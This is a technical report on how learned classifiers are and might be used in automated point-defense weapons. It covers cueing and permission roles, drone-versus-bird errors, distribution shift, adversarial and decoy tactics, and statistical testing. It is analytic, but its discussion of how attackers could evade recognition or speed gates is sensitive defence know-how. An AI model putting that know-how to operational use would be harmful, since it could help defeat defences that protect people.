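A frozen model keeps the same parameters after its release. Given the same input and software, it normally produces the same score, so investigators with a recording can reproduce a wrong clearance even if they can't explain it. The disadvantage is that the model doesn't adapt as drones change. It also has the same weaknesses on every ship that carries it. *GURU* (2026), a design for automating engineering work, cites research on nuclear plants that found that several systems fail together mainly because identical copies share software faults. The usual safeguard is to use different designs.

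A maker can retrain a model on new recordings, test it and release a new version, so that each version does not change while in use. Alternatively, the model can keep adjusting its parameters during operation, in which case nobody has tested the version that is running.

A classifier update can surprise its users even after testing. Two versions may each mistake 20 of 2,000 harmless objects for threats, but the 20 may be different objects. If a crew has learned that the old version reacts to gannets, the new one may ignore gannets and react to geese. Ahmad and colleagues describe how Thales can run recorded raw signals through a digital copy of its drone radar's processing software, so engineers can check refinements before sending them to radars in the field. This could reveal every recorded track whose label has changed, but not what the new version will do with a bird that nobody has recorded.

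Simplex was originally designed in part to make updates safe, and Hobbs and colleagues write that engineers need not verify the safety mechanism again when the primary controller changes. In a point defense, this applies to the gates, because no update to the classifier can make the weapon fire outside W, or outside R if the classifier only has a veto. But the number of gulls cleared and missiles rejected can change with every version, so someone has to measure both again after each update.

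Under the Department of Defense directive, a modified autonomous weapon needs new senior approval if its algorithms or targets change enough to fall outside the earlier approval. Operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms and bases against objects in urgent or massed attacks are exempt from that review, so a retrained classifier in a point defense might never reach senior officials. The armed services must still test changes and monitor for any that require more testing. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a June 2026 presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

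The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which reprints a Pentagon release on counter-drone systems, reports that the military services will not repeat a weapons-safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. It is unclear whether loading new parameters into unchanged hardware would count as a material change.

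The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which identify targets. Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

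## Which weapons use learned recognition so far

Armed forces and manufacturers have so far used learned recognition mostly for cueing and ranking, in which software flags an object or suggests a weapon and a person decides whether to fire. No public account of the weapons below describes a classifier that can block a shot. Only Trophy might use a classifier to help release shots without human approval, and the evidence for that is a single trade article.

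Manufacturers also use "artificial intelligence" for software that aims a gun or tracks a moving object without identifying it. The label means little unless someone explains what the software learned from data and who authorizes firing.

### Software that advises a ship's crew

In May 2021, two British warships, the destroyer HMS Dragon and the frigate HMS Lancaster, tried the programs Startle and Sycoiea during a three-week exercise off Scotland. Startle has a cueing role. According to the Royal Navy (2021), it gives real-time recommendations and alerts to the sailors who monitor nearby aircraft and missiles. Sycoiea, which mainly has a ranking role, evaluates threats to the ship and the wider force and helps the crew match weapons to them.

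The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence used at sea for first time* reports that the ships tested the programs against a supersonic missile threat. With an alert five seconds earlier, a crew would learn of a missile flying at 750 m/s when it was almost 4 km farther out, so this kind of advice could help. But speed and course rules recognize supersonic missiles better than any other target, so the test provides little evidence about how the programs handle drones and birds. Janes' *RN evaluates AI decision aids as part of 'ASD/FS-21'* calls both programs "tactical decision aids". Neither is confirmed to have entered regular service.

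An American program, IRIS, has a similar purpose. Defense One's *Navy expands use of AI for target spotting, tracking* (2025) reports that IRIS's developer, Rebellion Defense, is adapting it to work with Aegis and another Navy combat system. IRIS helps sailors spot and track objects, predict their behavior and assign weapons to them. The company's chief executive, Ben FitzGerald, said it would flag, for example, a small, very slow aircraft that identifies itself as an airliner, or a supposed oil tanker moving faster than any known tanker.

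Both checks would be useful to a busy crew, but a programmer could write them as ordinary rules that compare a claimed identity with a measured speed, without learned parameters. FitzGerald's examples don't show which parts of IRIS need learned parameters.

The Navy awarded the contract in 2024 and extended it by 14 months in 2025 so the company could put prototypes on two ships and test them in 2026. A Navy official said at the time only that the service was pursuing testing plans. Whether the tests at sea took place is unconfirmed.

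Other Navy work is at an earlier stage. *NPS Develops AI Solution to Automate Drone Defense with High Energy Lasers* (Linehan, 2025) describes Naval Postgraduate School research on software that would make targeting assessments for ships' lasers. NAVAIR (2026), a June briefing from the Navy's aviation command, invites companies to propose machine learning that detects, tracks and classifies drones. Its other topics include drone swarms and drones that disguise their signatures. These projects suggest that the Navy doesn't think its existing tools are good enough.

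### New weights for Aegis

Aegis is the best candidate for a system in which learned parameters have replaced work that engineers did by hand. According to Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats and More* (2026), the company collects data from a ship's missions and processes them at its AI center, where specialists produce new "weights" files (weights are a model's parameters). Once loaded, the files help the radar distinguish true threats from other tracks. The company says this process used to take weeks of manual work and now takes hours.

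According to the article, the ship's Aegis software changes only when someone loads a new file, so the model stays fixed between updates, despite the article's opening claim that Aegis adapts continuously. Lockheed Martin and the Navy want to move the processing onto the ship, which would bring the learning close to real time. Two destroyers that had sailed in different waters could then have different model weights as well as different doctrine statements.

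New weights could affect automatic fire even if the doctrine statements stay the same, and a crew would not notice the change by reading its doctrine list. A statement can act only on a track that the radar software has kept. If new weights made the software dismiss a faint missile echo as a false alarm, the statement that would have engaged the missile would never apply. If they made the software keep more faint echoes, the same statement could apply to more objects.

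This is an inference from how such systems are built, but Lockheed Martin has not reported it. Its article is publicity and gives no error rates or account of who authorizes firing. According to the article, machine learning also identifies the best weapon for each threat, which would be a ranking role.

The Mk 38 Mod 4, the Navy's newest small gun, also connects to Aegis. Kunstmann (2026), in *NSWCDD delivers next-generation MK 38 defense system*, describes it as a 30 mm gun with an electro-optical sight and an operator console, meant for use against drones and fast unmanned boats. In a July 2022 test, it identified, tracked and hit targets on the water and in the air. The destroyer USS Mustin received it first, and engineers are still settling the configuration for other ships. Kunstmann mentions no learned recognition, and an operator looking at a screen could have identified the targets.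 Any effect of the Aegis weights on the gun would come through the tracks Aegis passes to it.

### Turrets that wait for approval

The Defense Innovation Unit's project for remotely operated gun turrets stopped accepting proposals on May 15, 2026. Military Times reports that the software must distinguish drones weighing up to 55 pounds (25 kg) from birds and other harmless objects faster than a human operator can. The project also has a "secondary focus" on vehicles and "man-sized targets". Later phases cover ships and moving vehicles, with guns that can point straight up, and then aiming aids for weapons that soldiers carry.

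Bidders must keep a human in the loop, which limits the software to cueing. They must also follow the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI or be disqualified immediately. No contract winners have been confirmed.

Bullfrog, a robotic machine gun from Allen Control Systems, uses cameras and computer vision to find, identify and track a target. The mount aims the gun, and an operator then approves the shot. Sampson (2026), in *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand*, reports that the company announced in July that the Marine Corps had chosen Bullfrog for L-MADIS, a counter-drone system carried on two light vehicles that relies mainly on electronic warfare. The Army and Navy already use Bullfrog. TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* (2026) reports that the Marines' initial prototype contract is worth $6.2 million.

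In an ordinary turret, a soldier finds the drone, identifies it and aims. Bullfrog's software does these tasks, but the soldier still decides whether to fire. The classifier in Bullfrog has not replaced any rules about speed and course. Phalanx already uses such rules to fire by itself, so a classifier would change the basis on which it fires.

TechSpot objects that the operator's approval "means little" when software has selected, tracked and recommended the target, but how much it means depends on the time and image available. A drone flying at 30 m/s takes about 27 seconds to cross the gun's 800 m range, which is enough time for an operator with a magnified image to see that a target is a gull and reject it. An operator facing ten drones at once will probably rely on the software, as the Patriot crew did in 2003.

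TechSpot also points to company footage in which Bullfrog switches from air to ground targets, and it saw no visible safeguard against selecting people. The footage suggests that the same turret could be used against people, which Phalanx's speed gate would rule out, but promotional footage can't establish which limits the Marines' version will have.

Software can automate much of a gunner's work without recognizing anything. In April 2026, the US Army tested aiming software on a remotely operated turret at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland, and the turret shot down small drones from a moving vehicle. In *US Army tests fire control software that helps moving vehicles kill drones*, Sampson (2026) describes how the software uses sensor data to constantly update the aim, but does not mention learned recognition.

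### Combat reports and product launches

Ukraine's Sky Sentinel is a .50-caliber machine gun on a robotic mount that can turn 360 degrees. The newsletter austereaero reports that on October 5, 2026, Ukrainian Air Force spokesman Yurii Ihnat said robotic machine-gun turrets had shot down Russian jet-powered drones, and it connects his statement with Sky Sentinel. According to official Ukrainian descriptions cited in the newsletter, the turret captures a target, works out its trajectory and calculates when and where to fire. Those descriptions also say that similar turrets with AI detect and track drones automatically.

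Aiming at a fast drone is harder than recognizing it. At 300 miles per hour (134 m/s), a drone moves about 170 m sideways while a bullet averaging 800 m/s travels 1 km, so the gun must aim far ahead of it. A drone that fast would pass the hypothetical 100 m/s speed gate used earlier, which no bird would pass. The reported kills are therefore better evidence that the turret can aim than that it can tell a slow drone from a bird. The official descriptions don't make clear whether a person approves each shot.

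Northrop Grumman unveiled Raid Hunter in August 2026. *AI-guided chain gun fires steerable bullets to shred drone swarms* (Szondy, 2026) describes it as a 50 mm gun that fires up to 200 guided rounds a minute and uses "AI sensors". That phrase could refer to a drone classifier, software that merges data from several sensors, or something else, so on its own it doesn't establish any of the four roles.

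### Trophy and Iron Fist

Egozi's March 2026 article on Trophy makes the strongest claim about AI in a weapon that fires without someone approving each shot. It reports that Rafael has added AI throughout Trophy's sensing and decision-making, which helps it better detect, classify and intercept drones, missiles and grenades and shortens the time from detection to interception. It also reports that newer versions use AI to combine data from several sensors.

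If a learned classifier decides which tracks count as threats, it helps to release fire and may have the permission role. But Egozi's description would also fit a neural network that cleans up radar echoes before a track exists, or one that calculates when to launch the interceptor, and neither would be a classifier. The article gives no details of the model, its training data or its errors.

A classifier would probably have to work differently for drones and grenades, because a grenade's flight is far too short for radar to collect several seconds of data. The older test of an object's course already suits grenades, so any learned labels would matter most for slow drones.

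Two Rafael representatives have described the company's anti-drone work without mentioning AI. One, speaking to Calibre Defence in January 2025, credited software upgrades and minor hardware changes. The other, business development manager Guy Bitton, says in Shephard Media's *How innovations in force protection are reshaping modern combat*, an article sponsored by Rafael, that Trophy can stop attack drones and missiles from above. "Software upgrades" could include a neural network, so these statements neither confirm nor contradict Egozi.

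Rafael has been more open about a change of radar. In June 2026, EuroTrophy, the joint venture that sells Trophy in Europe, presented a version with a choice of two radars. According to Prus (2026), in *EuroTrophy presents Trophy active protection system configuration with drone defence features*, the standard radar works in the S band (2 to 4 GHz) and the new one in the X band (8 to 12 GHz). The new radar is meant to be better at detecting and tracking large numbers of slow objects, according to a Hungarian news report, hirado.hu's *Új védelmi rendszert kapnak a Leopard tankok* (2026).

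The physics supports this, since rotor echoes spread more widely at shorter wavelengths. For the quadcopter rotor in the earlier example, the spread at 3 GHz is less than a third of the spread at 10 GHz. The wider spread would help a fixed rule that looked for rotor echoes as much as it would help a learned classifier.

The new version also carries eight interceptor drones on the back of the turret and can send target data to a remotely operated gun. Each interceptor launched at a bird by mistake uses up an eighth of the supply. hirado.hu does not specify whether the crew must approve a launch.

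The report also cites Rafael's figures of more than 2,000 vehicles equipped with Trophy and more than two million operating hours since 2011. Most of that record comes from versions built to stop rockets and missiles, so it is weak evidence that a new drone classifier works.

Iron Fist combines radar with infrared cameras, so a learned classifier could use images as well as radar tracks, but TWZ does not mention one. The US Army is adding Iron Fist to some of its Bradley fighting vehicles, and in January 2026 Elbit received a $228 million contract to supply more over three years. Several European countries have ordered it for CV90 fighting vehicles, according to Shephard. The Army's purchases show confidence in the system as a whole but are not evidence of how it recognizes drones.

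### Phalanx and CIWS-II

The public accounts of Phalanx describe better sensors but no learned threat logic. Military Aerospace's *Navy taps RTX Raytheon to upgrade radar-guided MK 15 Phalanx* reports a $205.1 million order to upgrade and overhaul the guns by January 2029, and lists only the familiar automatic functions. The upgrade improves defense against drones, fast boats and low-flying aircraft, according to Military Aerospace's *RTX Raytheon to upgrade shipboard air defense gun with infrared sensors*.

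In January 2024, the Phalanx on USS Gravely destroyed a Houthi missile in the Red Sea moments before impact, according to Seapower's *RTX's Raytheon Awarded $205 Million Contract*. The Phalanx's original rules were written for this kind of target.

In these accounts, the Navy and RTX advertise automatic fire and new cameras, but not learned recognition. This does not rule out a classifier in the software, since the code is not public and a contract notice for overhauls would not normally describe how the software evaluates threats.

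LIG Nex1 is developing South Korea's CIWS-II to replace imported guns such as Phalanx. Yang reports in *Targeting Ground Drones After Naval Interception Systems* that its radar updates a track ten times a second, compared with about once a second for older mechanical radars. In three seconds, it therefore gives a rule or a classifier 30 positions to use instead of about three.

Army Recognition's *South Korea completes CIWS-II facility to move away from US-made systems* lists television, infrared and short-wave infrared cameras on the CIWS-II gun, along with automatic and manual modes. LIG Nex1 plans to finish developing the gun in 2027 and put it into service by 2030. The company tests it on a platform that imitates a ship in rough seas, using artificial signals that copy the radar echoes of missiles or drones. These tests check whether the gun can keep following a target, but not whether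 it can tell drones from birds.

None of these accounts mentions AI. Bizhankook, a South Korean news site, reports that the military wants to develop CIWS-II further to counter drone swarms. Learned recognition could be added at that stage.

### Replacements, additions and claims

No public account documents a point defense that has replaced its rules for opening fire with a learned classifier. In Aegis, machine learning has replaced part of the manual work of adjusting the radar software. Startle, Sycoiea, IRIS and Bullfrog are additions that help people who still decide whether to fire, and the Defense Innovation Unit wants to buy another such system. Claims that Trophy and Raid Hunter use AI lack technical detail.

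| Role | System | Sensor | What is learned | Who releases fire | Status in late 2026 | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cueing | Startle | Ship's sensors | Alerts, method undisclosed | Crew | Tried in 2021, later use unconfirmed | Government, trade press |
| Cueing | IRIS | Ship's sensors | Flags for unusual objects, method undisclosed | Crew | Ship tests planned for 2026, unconfirmed | Maker's chief executive |
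| Cueing | Defense Innovation Unit project | Left to bidders | Telling drones from birds | Operator | Proposals closed in May | Government requirement |
| Cueing | Bullfrog | Cameras | Finding and identifying targets | Operator | In Army and Navy use, Marine prototype ordered | Maker, trade press |
| Ranking | Sycoiea | Ship's sensors | Threat evaluation and weapon choice | Crew | Tried in 2021, later use unconfirmed | Government, trade press |
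| Cueing and ranking, possibly more | Aegis | Radar | Weights that separate threats from other tracks | Crew, or doctrine statements | Maker describes it as in use | Maker |
| Possibly permission | Trophy | Radar | Detection, classification and interception (claimed) | The system | Weapon in service, AI unconfirmed | Trade article, unnamed sources |
| Unclear | Sky Sentinel | Cameras and other sensors | Detection and tracking (claimed) | Undisclosed | In combat | Officials, newsletter |
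| Unclear | Raid Hunter | "AI sensors" | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Unveiled in August | Press coverage of launch |
| None public | Iron Fist | Radar, infrared cameras | Nothing disclosed | The system | On order for Bradleys | Maker, trade press |
| None public | Mk 38 Mod 4 | Electro-optical sight | Nothing disclosed | Undisclosed, has an operator console | On its first ship | Navy |
| None public | Phalanx | Radar, infrared camera | Nothing disclosed | The system in automatic mode, otherwise the operator | In service, upgrades until 2029 | Trade press, Navy |
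| None public | CIWS-II | Radar, several cameras | Nothing disclosed | The system or the operator | In development | Maker, trade press |

The entries marked "none public" could go out of date without anyone outside the manufacturer or the armed forces noticing. The Rafael representative told Calibre Defence that the company had quickly updated hundreds of Trophy systems during the recent fighting, all on the same hardware. A manufacturer could add a learned classifier to a weapon the same way, without changing how the vehicle looks.

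## Errors on unfamiliar or deceptive targets

A weapon with a classifier will eventually encounter an object unlike anything its developers recorded. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it receives in use. A new drone model, a coastline with different birds, a different radar, or fog can cause it.

A gate's response to a new object can be predicted from the object's speed and course, as the earlier worked examples showed. Under the same invented limits, the gun would ignore a new drone flying at 60 m/s and could engage a version flying at 140 m/s. Ignoring the slower version may be a bad mistake, but anyone who knows the drone's speed can foresee it. To learn how a classifier would label the drone, someone has to obtain recordings of it, or a good simulation, and run the software on them.

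### New drones and new birds

Luo and colleagues measured the effect in simulation. They trained their radar network on all 15 kinds of drone and bird in their collection. Then they trained it on only two small quadcopters, a crow and an eagle, and tested it on all 15 again. For some of the 15 kinds, the table gives the share of samples that the network labeled "drone".

| Object | Trained on all 15 kinds | Trained on two quadcopters, crow and eagle |
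|---|---|---|
| DJI Avata, a quadcopter | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| DJI Inspire 2, a larger quadcopter | 99.3% | 91.2% |
| Six-rotor drone | 99.6% | 66.8% |
| Ehang air taxi, eight rotors | 99.9% | 4.5% |
| Crow | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| Pigeon | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Seagull | 0.6% | 10.6% |
| Parrot | 1.2% | 11.8% |

The network classified one unfamiliar quadcopter adequately but failed on the air taxi. It was trained on neither pigeons nor gulls, yet it classified pigeons well and gulls poorly. In the earlier example of 2,000 harmless tracks a day, with one label per track, it would wrongly clear about 29 tracks a day if all were crows and about 211 if all were gulls.

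Adding examples reduced some errors but increased others. Another training set replaced one of the quadcopters with the air taxi and the six-rotor drone, and added a kingfisher. The network then recognized both new aircraft more than 99% of the time, but its score on the Avata fell to 88.4%, and the share of owls it labeled drones rose from 2.1% to 6.1%. The echoes were simulated, so the exact figures would differ on a real radar.

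The experiment counts the air taxi as a drone, although such aircraft can carry passengers. A weapon that used the fully trained network would label it a target 99.9% of the time, and the experiment would score that label as correct.

The same drone can produce different radar echoes. Ahmad and colleagues note that rotors typically have to spin faster to lift a heavier load, so a classifier trained on empty quadcopters would receive a different signature from an armed one of the same model. Spectrograms also vary with the radar's wavelength. The two radars now offered for Trophy work at different wavelengths, so a network trained on data from one would receive quite different spectrograms from the other.

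Classifiers sometimes work on new types of target. Ahmad and colleagues tested three on a real 3.5 kg quadcopter, and one of them performed reasonably well even though it had been trained only on simulated echoes. But they regard the shortage of representative data as the main obstacle to a classifier that works on a wide range of drones, because drones differ in size, design, speed, flight path and viewing angle, and nobody can record every combination.

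### From one site or camera to another

In *Countering Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems with Advanced Data Analysis and Machine Learning*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, Miske (2023) used radar tracks of birds and drones from two training environments to look for models that work well in both. Thermal cameras measure in more detail what happens when a detector moves.

Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, trained the same YOLO detector separately on several public collections of thermal video and tested each version on all of them. They scored the results by mean average precision (mAP) with a lenient 25% overlap requirement. The CST collection covers many landscapes, from open water to city streets. The Hamburg collection has training recordings from a harbor and test recordings from a university campus. A camera on another drone filmed the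 LRDDv3 collection, which stores heat as false color instead of gray.

| Trained on | Tested on CST | Tested on Hamburg | Tested on LRDDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CST | 0.747 | 0.732 | 0.010 |
| Hamburg | 0.291 | 0.685 | 0.002 |
| LRDDv3 | 0.426 | 0.746 | 0.418 |

The drops are large but hard to predict. The detector trained on CST did slightly better on the Hamburg campus than the one trained in Hamburg's harbor, yet it found almost nothing in LRDDv3. Training set size doesn't explain the pattern, since LRDDv3 has the fewest training images of the three, yet the detector trained on it did better on CST than the Hamburg detector did. Scores also depended far more on the choice of training data than on the choice of network.

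In part of the Hamburg collection, two thermal cameras filmed the same flights from different viewpoints. A detector trained on the InfraTec camera scored 0.614 on the FLIR camera's pictures, almost as good as the 0.625 of a detector trained on the FLIR. A detector trained on the FLIR scored only 0.459 on the InfraTec's pictures, compared with 0.690 for one trained on the InfraTec. If an armed force changed cameras without retraining its detector, the detector could score almost as well as a retrained one or a third lower, depending on which camera it was trained on.

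Lenhard and colleagues also found that text the camera printed on the picture set off false detections. When the camera adjusted its contrast in another sequence, the detector lost a drone that was still plainly visible. In CST, the detector consistently labeled aircraft as drones, which in a weapon could mean firing at a friendly plane.

A drone's surroundings affected detection as much as the camera did. A detector trained and tested on the CST dataset missed 12% of drones over water, 22% against the sky and 68% in urban areas. It missed 65% of drones that were about as warm as their background and 38% of the others. These results suggest that it would miss fewer drones when defending a ship than when defending a vehicle in a town. The detector used a low confidence threshold of 0.25, and a higher threshold would increase the miss rates.

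Classifiers are hard to prepare for bad weather because developers have few pictures of drones in it. In *Beyond Clear Skies*, Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2026) found that the real footage in public drone datasets contains almost no visible rain, snow or fog. Datasets that list rain or snow mostly show gray skies or snow on the ground. The researchers rendered 55,187 artificial pictures of drones over cities in different seasons and weather. Adding these to the training data reduced both missed drones and false alarms on real pictures, and worked best alongside more general artificial data.

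### High scores on unfamiliar objects

A classifier's score might be expected to drop when an object is strange. Often it doesn't. The echo-width classifier described earlier scores an object of width 8 at 0.88. Now suppose that a drifting balloon returns an echo of width 2, narrower than any drone in the training data. The formula gives

1 / (1 + e^(0.5 × 2 − 6)) = 0.993

The balloon gets a higher score than the drones did because the formula has learned only that narrow echoes mean drones, and does not measure how far an object lies from the examples. Larger networks can make the same kind of error. *OSAD* (2024) cites an early study which found that most image detectors were overconfident when they mistook an unknown type of object for a known one.

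Calibration adjusts scores so that they match observed frequencies. Developers sort held-out examples by score and check whether, say, nine in ten of those near 0.9 are drones. If the scores are too high, a common remedy is to divide the network's raw output by a constant before converting it to a score. A raw output of 4 becomes a score of 0.98, but dividing it by 2 first gives 0.88. This brings the scores closer to the observed frequencies without changing their order, so the balloon would still score higher than the drones.

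Calibration also holds only for the mix of objects in the held-out data, because of the rare-drone effect described earlier. If a score of 0.9 is accurate when drones and birds are equally common, the same score corresponds to a probability of only about 0.45% when one track in 2,000 is a drone.

The score fluctuations described earlier can be large even for known kinds of drone. In the recordings that Ahmad and colleagues used, drones scored 0.76 on average, and a single drone's scores typically varied by about 0.17 around their average. A threshold of 0.9 would reject many of the updates in those recordings.

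An evidential network, such as the one by Li and colleagues, can leave most of its belief uncommitted when a track is short or noisy. Their method is meant for imprecise data rather than new types of object. A long, clean track of an unfamiliar drone may produce strong evidence for "bird", because the network learned what counts as evidence from the same limited training examples.

*Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) defines open-set recognition as labeling known classes correctly and labeling everything else "unknown". The usual approach is to draw a boundary around the known examples and reject whatever falls outside it.

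Kulhandjian and Aslanyan (2026), in *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification via 5G Micro-Doppler*, write that ordinary classifiers "fail silently" on unseen drones. They simulated five types of drone and one type of bird, left one to three of the drone types out of training, and tested whether the software flagged them as unfamiliar. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that the software rates a random unfamiliar object as less familiar than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

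The classifiers labeled known types correctly in up to 97% of cases, but their AUROC for telling unseen types from known ones was only 0.245 to 0.630. In one test, the version trained on physically realistic generated echoes reached 93.9% accuracy on known types but an AUROC of 0.245, meaning it usually rated an unseen racing drone as more familiar than drones and birds of the types it was trained on.

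In the main comparison, that version had an AUROC of 0.557. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar objects follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUROC would catch only about 7% of unfamiliar objects when set to wrongly reject 5% of familiar ones.

Kulhandjian and Aslanyan emphasize a different result: their method sorts unseen drones into separate types. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.965, against 0.007 after training on ordinary generated data. But a classifier trained without generated data scored 0.970, so the physics in their method mostly prevented the harm that ordinary generated data caused. Sorting unseen drones could help analysts prepare the next update, but it is of little use to a weapon that has not identified them as unfamiliar.

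Once analysts have named a new type, they can add it to the classifier, but training on new classes can make a network worse at recognizing old ones. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) describes a classifier that identifies drones by their radio signals and limits this problem by reusing a small set of old examples during training.

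### Disguise, decoys and adversarial signals

The errors described so far were accidental, but an enemy can also produce unfamiliar data on purpose. One obvious way is to use bird-like drones, such as those in the tests by Nucum. A flapping-wing drone has no rotors, so its radar return lacks the feature that best separates drones from birds.

*Data-driven classification approaches for radar bird-drone surveillance* (White, 2024) gives some idea of how much accuracy falls when rotor echoes are not visible. White recorded 564 drone flights and 932 bird tracks with two radars over central Birmingham, at ranges of up to 5 km. His network classified drones correctly more than 98% of the time when their rotor echoes were visible and about 90% of the time when they were not, at least a fivefold rise in errors. The drones without visible echoes were ordinary ones with weak rotor echoes. A drone built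 to imitate a bird would probably be harder to recognize, but it would eventually have to fly toward its target, and the course test would detect that.

Decoys can defeat a defense even when the classifier is right. Russia has sent cheap, often unarmed drones alongside its attack drones to draw Ukrainian fire. A classifier that labels one "drone" is correct, but the gun still uses ammunition and time on it. If a gun takes two seconds to engage each of ten drones and half are decoys, the decoys take up 10 of the 20 seconds. Rule-based systems can also be drawn into firing at the wrong target. In 1991, USS Jarrett's Phalanx fired on chaff meant to deceive an Iraqi missile.

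Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a network mislabels them. *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, a 2025 paper, tested such inputs on five detectors that look for drones in images of radio signals. It used altered recordings as well as physical experiments, where it counted missed signals. The researchers designed the interference using stand-in detectors, which tests whether keeping a model secret protects it.

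The detectors in that work pick up radio transmissions, so its results can't be converted into an error rate for a radar classifier. Altering a recording is much easier than altering an echo in flight, where distance, angle and noise keep changing, so a high error rate on altered recordings alone would be weak evidence of how a weapon performs in the field.

Attackers can also exploit fixed rules if they learn the limits, for example by flying at 90 m/s when the minimum speed for engagement is 100 m/s. But the defender can calculate how much this slows the attack. A drone at 90 m/s needs 56 seconds to cover 5 km, compared with 17 seconds for a missile at 300 m/s, so a crew has more time to identify it and fire manually. An operator can also change the speed limit in moments, provided the new limit would not cause the weapon to fire on nearby birds or friendly aircraft. Updating a classifier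 to counter a new disguise takes longer because it requires recordings, training and testing.

### Consequences for the veto and permission roles

The table sets out what each of these errors leads to in the two roles.

| Error | Veto role | Permission role |
|---|---|---|
| New threat labeled harmless | The weapon holds fire at a missile that the old rules would have engaged | A slow drone gets through, as it would have under the old gates |
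| New harmless object labeled a threat | No change, because the rules would have fired anyway | The weapon fires at an object that the old gates excluded |
| Drone disguised as a bird | Little effect, because it is usually too slow for the old gates | The drone gets through |
| Decoy recognized as a drone | The weapon fires only if the decoy passes the old gates | The weapon spends ammunition and time on it |

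A weapon in the permission role would have fired at some gulls if it had used the partly trained network that Luo and colleagues simulated. It would have held fire on the air taxi only because the network misclassified the taxi as a bird.

The Hamburg detector missed 76% of drones on the campus, but only 0.4% of its detections were false. A weapon that needed the detector's confirmation before each shot would seldom have endangered anything other than a drone, but it would have stopped few drones because the detector would have blocked most of its shots at them.

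An "unknown" label helps only if designers decide how the weapon responds to it. The fallback suggested earlier for a failed runtime check would also work here. The weapon would apply the old gates to fast objects and leave slow ones to the operator. It would still fire at an unfamiliar missile, but a slow drone could avoid automatic fire by looking unfamiliar, even if it did not resemble a bird.

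## Testing a classifier that can release fire

Before a classifier may clear a weapon to fire, someone has to show how often it will be wrong. Fixed gates need a different test because testers can check their limits directly.

### Checking limits and sampling cases

To test the invented minimum speed of 100 m/s, an engineer can fly one target at 95 m/s and another at 105 m/s. If the gun ignores the first and engages the second, nobody needs to try 40 or 60 m/s, because a rule that compares speed with a fixed limit cannot reject 95 and accept 60. The worked example had four limits (closing, miss distance, minimum speed and maximum speed), so testing both sides of each takes eight conditions, or 80 flights if each is flown ten times to allow for radar error. Testers also check the physics, such as how accurately the radar measures speed at long range and whether the bullets arrive where the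 computer predicts.

Boundary tests don't reveal what the rules leave out, such as the battleship behind USS Jarrett's target in 1991.

A classifier has no clear boundaries for testers to check. One that labels a gull correctly may still mislabel a gannet. Testers can't try every possible input; for example, a model that takes 100 measurements, each with ten possible values, has 10¹⁰⁰ possible inputs. They therefore run the classifier on a sample of objects and estimate its error rate from the results.

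### The rule of three

Suppose a classifier has a probability p of mislabeling any harmless object. The chance that it makes no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. If the true error rate were 3/n or more, a clean run would happen at most one time in 20. After n clean trials, testers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

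The table applies it to three claims. The last column uses the earlier example of 2,000 harmless tracks a day entering the widened gates.

| Claim about the error rate | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error | Time for the clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 3.6 hours |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 1.5 days |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 15 days |

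In that example, the classifier had to make no more than one error per 19,000 harmless objects for nine in ten of its decisions to fire to be correct. Showing that it met this limit would take about 57,000 tracks of harmless objects without an error, or four weeks of tracks.

Harmless objects are plentiful. The Thales radar described earlier formed about 8,000 tracks an hour, so it could supply 30,000 in under four hours. Hostile drones are much scarcer, and missiles scarcer still, so testing how many threats the classifier misses is far more expensive than testing how many birds it clears.

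### Trials that repeat each other

The rule of three assumes independent trials, which successive labels on one track are not.

A standard correction estimates how many independent trials a set of repeated ones is worth. If each of N objects gets m labels, and ρ is the correlation between labels on the same object, then

effective trials ≈ Nm/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose 300 gulls get 100 labels each, and the correlation between labels of the same gull, ρ, is 0.5. The 30,000 labels are then equivalent to only about 590 independent trials. If none of the labels are wrong, the test supports an error rate below roughly 1 in 200. Treating the labels as independent would incorrectly give a limit of 1 in 10,000.

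Tracks can also resemble one another. Thirty thousand birds recorded on one afternoon at one harbor share the weather, the season and the radar, and many belong to the same flocks. Testers can record under more varied conditions, but then each condition has fewer trials. If 30,000 tracks are divided equally among four kinds of weather and five kinds of background, each of the 20 combinations gets 1,500, enough to support a rate below 1 in 500. The breakdown is still worthwhile, because an average would hide differences like the one in the thermal detector's performance between water and urban areas.

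### Simulations and the shortage of live firings

A computer can run a million simulated trials overnight. If the classifier makes no errors in them, its error rate inside the simulation is below 3 in a million. But suppose 1% of real objects produce echoes that the simulator never generates. The simulated trials contain no evidence about those objects, so the real error rate could be as high as 1%. Only comparison with real measurements can lower that figure, however many simulated trials are run.

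The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees realistic testing of major American weapons. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office accepts that the military needs simulation because live tests of every combat scenario are "simply not feasible". It wants testers to validate simulations continuously against physical tests.

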